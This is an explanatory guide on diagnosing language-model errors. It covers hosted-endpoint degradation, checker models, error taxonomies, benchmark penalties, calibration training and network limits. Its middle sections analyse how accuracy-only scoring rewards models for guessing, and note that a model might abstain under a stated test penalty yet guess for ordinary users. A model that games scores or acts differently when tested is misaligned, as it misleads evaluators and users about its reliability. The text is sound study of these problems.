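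The service that runs a model can also cause errors. Many companies host the same open models and cut costs by storing the weights at lower precision, rewriting low-level code or limiting the length of answers. In its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared 103 hosted services with reference copies of the same models that it ran itself, and 24 of the services scored significantly lower. If the comparison has the usual 5% error rate, chance would explain only two or three of these. Retraining can't be the right remedy here, because the services start from the same trained weights as the reference copies. A team that uses a hosted open model can rerun the questions it got wrong on a reference copy and change provider if the errors disappear.

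### Adding a checker and a review queue

Some errors persist even though every part of the system works, and the team can add a part to catch them. Suppose the invented team has a second model check the 200 answers produced before the prompt change and sends every flagged answer to a person.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Right answers | 10 | 164 | 174 |
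| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The checker flags 69% of the errors and 6% of the right answers. Among the 172 answers that go out without review, 8 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 13% to 4.7%. Reviewing 28 random answers instead of the 28 flagged ones would have found only three or four errors. At the earlier prices of $5 for a review and $50 for a wrong answer, the reviews cost $140 and prevent $900 in losses if the reviewers correct every flagged error. If they correct only 80% of them, about 12 errors still reach users.

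With 26 errors in the test, the checker's true detection rate could be from 50% to 83%. The workload could be higher than in the test, because 70% of users' questions have no exception or negation and the model makes fewer errors on them. If the checker performed equally well on both kinds of question, it would flag about 100 of every 1,000 answers, and more than half of the flagged answers would be correct. The errors it misses probably include some that both models make, and more reviewers won't help with those.

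### How many kinds of error one remedy can fix

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that a single remedy can often fix many failure modes. They separate four things that error analyses tend to mix up.

| Level | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | One observed error | The answer 92.5 to one question about lengths |
| Category | A label that researchers choose | "Numbers in different units" |
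| Latent mode | The underlying mechanism, which nobody observes directly | The model adds numbers without comparing their units |
| Intervention | A change that removes errors | A Python interpreter that does the calculation |

The number of error categories depends on how finely researchers divide the errors, so it may differ from the number of mechanisms or remedies. For example, Arbuzov and colleagues claim that one Python interpreter can remove execution errors in five categories: arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list manipulation and date arithmetic.

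Their evidence is good for arithmetic. In one study they cite, having the model write a program instead of calculating in words raised accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with large numbers, from 20.1% to 61.5%. In another, calculation mistakes fell from 30% of the failures to none. Nearly all the remaining failures came from faulty reasoning or misunderstood questions, which a calculator can't fix.

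For the other four categories, the claim is an inference. The paper's list of remedies gives no before-and-after figures for unit conversion, marks counting as a gap, and has no entries for lists or dates. An interpreter also calculates exactly what the model writes, so if the invented model enters 2.5 + 90, Python returns the same wrong answer, 92.5. The tool helps with units only if writing a program prompts the model to convert them.

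To test the claim, a team could write new questions in each of the five categories and run them with and without the interpreter. If arithmetic errors fell sharply with the interpreter but unit errors did not fall, that would show that the two need different remedies. The team could then try a calculator that rejects any attempt to add quantities in different units.

The claim has better support for code. Arbuzov and colleagues cite one study in which feedback from running programs repaired every bug in five of six classes. In another, such feedback helped with syntax errors and undefined names but not with faulty logic. A syntax error stops a program from running, so the feedback reveals it, but a program with faulty logic may run without an error message.

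Constrained decoding, another broad remedy, gives zero probability to any token that would break a required format, which rules out format errors completely. Arbuzov and colleagues say that it also covers the structural part of "missing required element", and that the two categories make up more than 20% of the failures in ErrorAtlas. Their shares add up to 23%, but missing elements account for 15.6 points, and a decoder can only force a field to exist. It wouldn't have made GPT-4o list the inactive ingredients of Tasmar. Constrained decoding would therefore fix less than 23% of the failures, and nobody has measured the actual share.

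A formula in the paper helps a team estimate what a set of remedies would achieve together. If p_i is the share of errors in category i and r_ij is the fraction of them that remedy j removes, the total share removed is

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_i p_i\max_j r_{ij}$$

The formula counts only the best remedy for each category. Reviewers attributed 48 of the original 120 invented errors to the model: 6 with units, 3 with changed rules, 16 with exceptions and 23 ungrouped. Suppose a calculator fixes half the unit errors, better search fixes all the changed rules, and the checker catches 69% of the errors with exceptions. Together, these remedies would remove about 17 of the 48 errors, or 36%. The 23 ungrouped errors limit this total because a team can't choose a targeted remedy for errors it doesn't understand.

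Arbuzov and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run. They expect a team that works in one fixed setting to need about 50 targeted remedies, because new failure modes turn up more and more slowly. They call this a planning figure, and it is based on the final number of categories in three published taxonomies, none of which recorded how that number grew as researchers read more errors.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

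Training is the most likely cause when a model still fails with the right document, a working tool and a clear prompt. It may also be the cause when a model keeps answering questions it has no means of answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain this second pattern in two steps in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern. For example, the model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model fresh from pretraining has an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should make up at least about 20% of birthdays. The result assumes that the model is calibrated in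 a weak sense, which pretraining encourages. A finished product can still avoid such errors, since a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise says "I don't know" would never make any.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the second step of the argument is that common benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way.

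A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. A model with probability p of being right can expect a score of

$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the evaluator sets t = L/(1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

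$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With t = 0.75, for example, a model loses three points for a wrong answer. The table applies four penalties to the original marks of the invented evaluation and compares a model that answers all 2,000 questions with one that abstains when its confidence is below 0.9.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Answers everything (invented) | Abstains below 0.9 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
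| 0 | 0 | 1,680 | 1,380 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,360 | 1,260 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 720 | 1,020 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1,200 | 300 |

The model is right on 60% of the less confident questions, so answering them pays at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

Real models show the same reversal. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was more accurate by two percentage points but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earned one point, a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

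### Testing the argument

Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. Each cell gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

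| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but improved every score that included a penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. The difference between the first two scores is the share of wrong answers, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5.

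The penalty had this effect even when the question didn't mention it. Stating it mainly helped the models without the safeguard, which abstained more often once they knew the penalty for an error. The evidence for penalties is therefore stronger than the evidence for open rubrics. The paper also reports that the safeguard helped under an open rubric with no penalty, but in that test a modified safeguard picked the better of two answers, so that result isn't evidence about abstaining.

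The experiment tests only which version of a finished system scores better. Measuring how much accuracy scoring has contributed to guessing would require comparing two copies of a model trained under different marking schemes. Accuracy scoring plausibly contributes, because developers choose between versions by their scores, but they also have commercial reasons to prefer a model that always answers.

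A penalty also can't stop a model from giving a wrong answer it is sure of, because at a confidence of 0.97, answering looks worthwhile at any threshold below that. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The safeguard also missed some of their errors because the model gave the same wrong answer twice. For high-confidence errors, the marking scheme needs to change the model's confidence during training as well as its decision to answer.

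Users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain when a test includes a penalty and still guess when a customer asks the same question without one. Developers should therefore test each question with and without a stated penalty.

Penalties also magnify the effect of faults in the evaluation. When a grader rejects a correct answer under ordinary marking, the model loses one point. With a penalty of 9, it loses ten, because it gets −9 instead of 1. The 22 grader errors in the invented evaluation would take away 220 points, compared with a score of 300 for the model that abstains below 0.9. A team should fix its answer key and grader before it introduces large penalties, and certainly before it trains a model on them.

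### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can also reward accurate confidence directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score of a single answer:

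$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 0.97 earns −0.94, while the same answer at 0.5 earns −0.25. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals p, so overstating and understating confidence both lower the reward. The first term grows with p, so the model earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding calibration alone would not favor correct answers, because a model could earn the full reward by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

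Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used in training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. That decline fits an older plot from OpenAI, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, which shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. It also fits the extreme token probabilities that Xie and colleagues found in models trained with reinforcement learning.

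Faulty marks distort this reward, just as they distort recalibration. An answer key that repeats a common misconception would teach the model to state it with high confidence. To judge the result, a team should compare the calibration error, the AUROC and the number of confident errors on new questions.

Training a model on missing facts is risky. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced false answers but later increased them. For facts that change often, such as legal age limits, retrieval is usually the better first remedy because the team can update a document without retraining the model.

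To confirm that training fixed a weakness, the team needs a control. It could train one copy of the model on questions with exceptions and another on the same number of ordinary questions, then test both on subjects that appeared in neither set. If both copies improve equally, the extra training helped in general and the exceptions made no difference. The team should also check that the first copy hasn't started to invent exceptions.

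### Knowing more and guessing less

Whether a model knows the answer and whether it abstains when it doesn't are separate properties. AA-Omniscience reports them separately. It tells models to answer only if they are confident, then sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its hallucination rate as

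$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly among the questions it doesn't get right. The net score, 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a), combines this rate with accuracy and uses the penalty of 1 from the argument above.

In the original 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had only 16% accuracy but a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply net scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku scored slightly higher despite its much lower accuracy. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models.

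The October 2026 version still shows this separation. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy but a hallucination rate of about 57%, compared with 4% for the two Gemini 4 models mentioned earlier. Artificial Analysis reports that LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, at 8%. A model whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters can thus avoid wrong answers better than most of the strongest models, although its low rate doesn't show that it knows much.

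A model with a high hallucination rate can still give users few wrong answers. Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered about 22% wrongly despite its much lower hallucination rate, because there were many more questions it could not answer correctly. The figures come from different versions of the test, but the newer version, used for Fable, dropped questions that had become too easy, so it should have been harder. A team that wants fewer wrong answers should compare models by the share of all questions they answer wrongly, and use the hallucination rate to decide whether to work on knowledge or on abstention.

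Some leaderboards now reward models for avoiding wrong answers as well as for accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its overall index of model ability, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong answers. Under the previous version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed part of that model's improvement to fewer hallucinations. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues want, since a developer can now raise a model's overall score by making it abstain more often.

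### Faults in the network itself

A fault lies in the network if no amount of training could remove it. A clear example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues use two sentences that should end differently: "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". The two words before "her" and "his" are "out of" in both sentences, so the model must give "her" the same probability each time. If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half the endings wrong, however good its training data. Current language models don't have this limit because they can use the whole sentence so far to predict the next word.

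Letter counting looks like a modern equivalent. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1. The model reads the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't receive the letters one by one. But DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The tokens made the task harder, but training the model to work in steps overcame the difficulty without changing how it splits text. One word is too little evidence to say how often models from late 2026 still miscount, so a team that needs letter counts should test its own model.

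A team can test whether tokenization causes an error by changing how the text splits into tokens while keeping the question the same, for example by putting spaces between the letters of a word or the digits of a number. If accuracy rises, the original split probably contributed to the error. However, the spaces also make the task easier by separating the characters for the model. For a letter-counting question, a better comparison uses many words of the same length that contain the counted letter equally often but split into different numbers of tokens.

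Depth of computation is another possible limit. In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers 4% of the time, in a study that Arbuzov and colleagues discuss. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If each product had the same independent chance of error, 59% accuracy on the smaller task would imply about 39% on the larger one. The actual drop was much steeper, so independent errors don't explain it. A team can test for such a limit by letting the model write out its intermediate steps. If that restores accuracy, the model needed more computation before answering, and its network doesn't have to change. The GPT-4 figures don't establish a limit for current models.

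Errors on long inputs are harder to diagnose because long inputs often contain harder tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of reasoning questions fell from 81.6% with about 10,000 tokens of text to 32.9% with more than 200,000. Arbuzov and colleagues point to BABILong, a test that varied the length of the text separately from the number of facts needed to answer. Most models did well on questions about a single fact in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and accuracy fell sharply as questions required more facts. A team can run the same comparison by adding irrelevant text around the same facts, then increasing the number of facts needed while keeping the length fixed. If only length matters, supplying just the relevant passage is a simple remedy. If the number of facts matters, the model may need to combine them in smaller steps.

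In all these cases, changing the prompt, the system or the training can work around a limit in the network. Replacing the network makes sense only if these workarounds fail or cost too much.

### Choosing a first remedy

The invented team has a stronger reason to start with the evaluation, since adjudication traced 72 of the 120 logged errors to the items or the grader. Maintainers routinely make such repairs to benchmarks that stay in use. For the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions, removed those that had become too easy and added new ones. Unchanged models scored two points lower on average. In November it corrected two answer keys in a test of long documents and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

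| Diagnosis | First remedy | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous | Repair the item and record a new version | Re-mark old answers if only the reference changed; collect new answers if the question changed |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Repair the grader | Re-mark the same answers, including a sample that passed |
| The model succeeds when someone breaks the task into steps | Change the prompt | Compare old and new prompts on unseen questions and count what the new one breaks |
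| The model succeeds with the correct document but not with the one it retrieved | Update or improve the search | Swap only the document on new questions |
| The method is right but the calculation is wrong | Add a calculator or interpreter | Run new questions with and without it, separately for each category |
| A hosted model fails where a reference copy succeeds | Change the provider or its settings | Run the same questions several times on both |
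| A second model catches errors that the first repeats | Add a checker and human review | Count errors caught, right answers flagged and errors missed |
| The model answers when it should abstain | Reward abstention and accurate confidence in training | Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at several penalties, on new subjects |
| The model fails with the right document, tool and prompt | Train it on the missing skill | Compare with a copy that had the same amount of unrelated training |
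| Errors change with token splits, text length or number of steps | Spell out the text, shorten it or allow intermediate steps; consider a new network if these fail | Vary one property and keep the rest of the question fixed |
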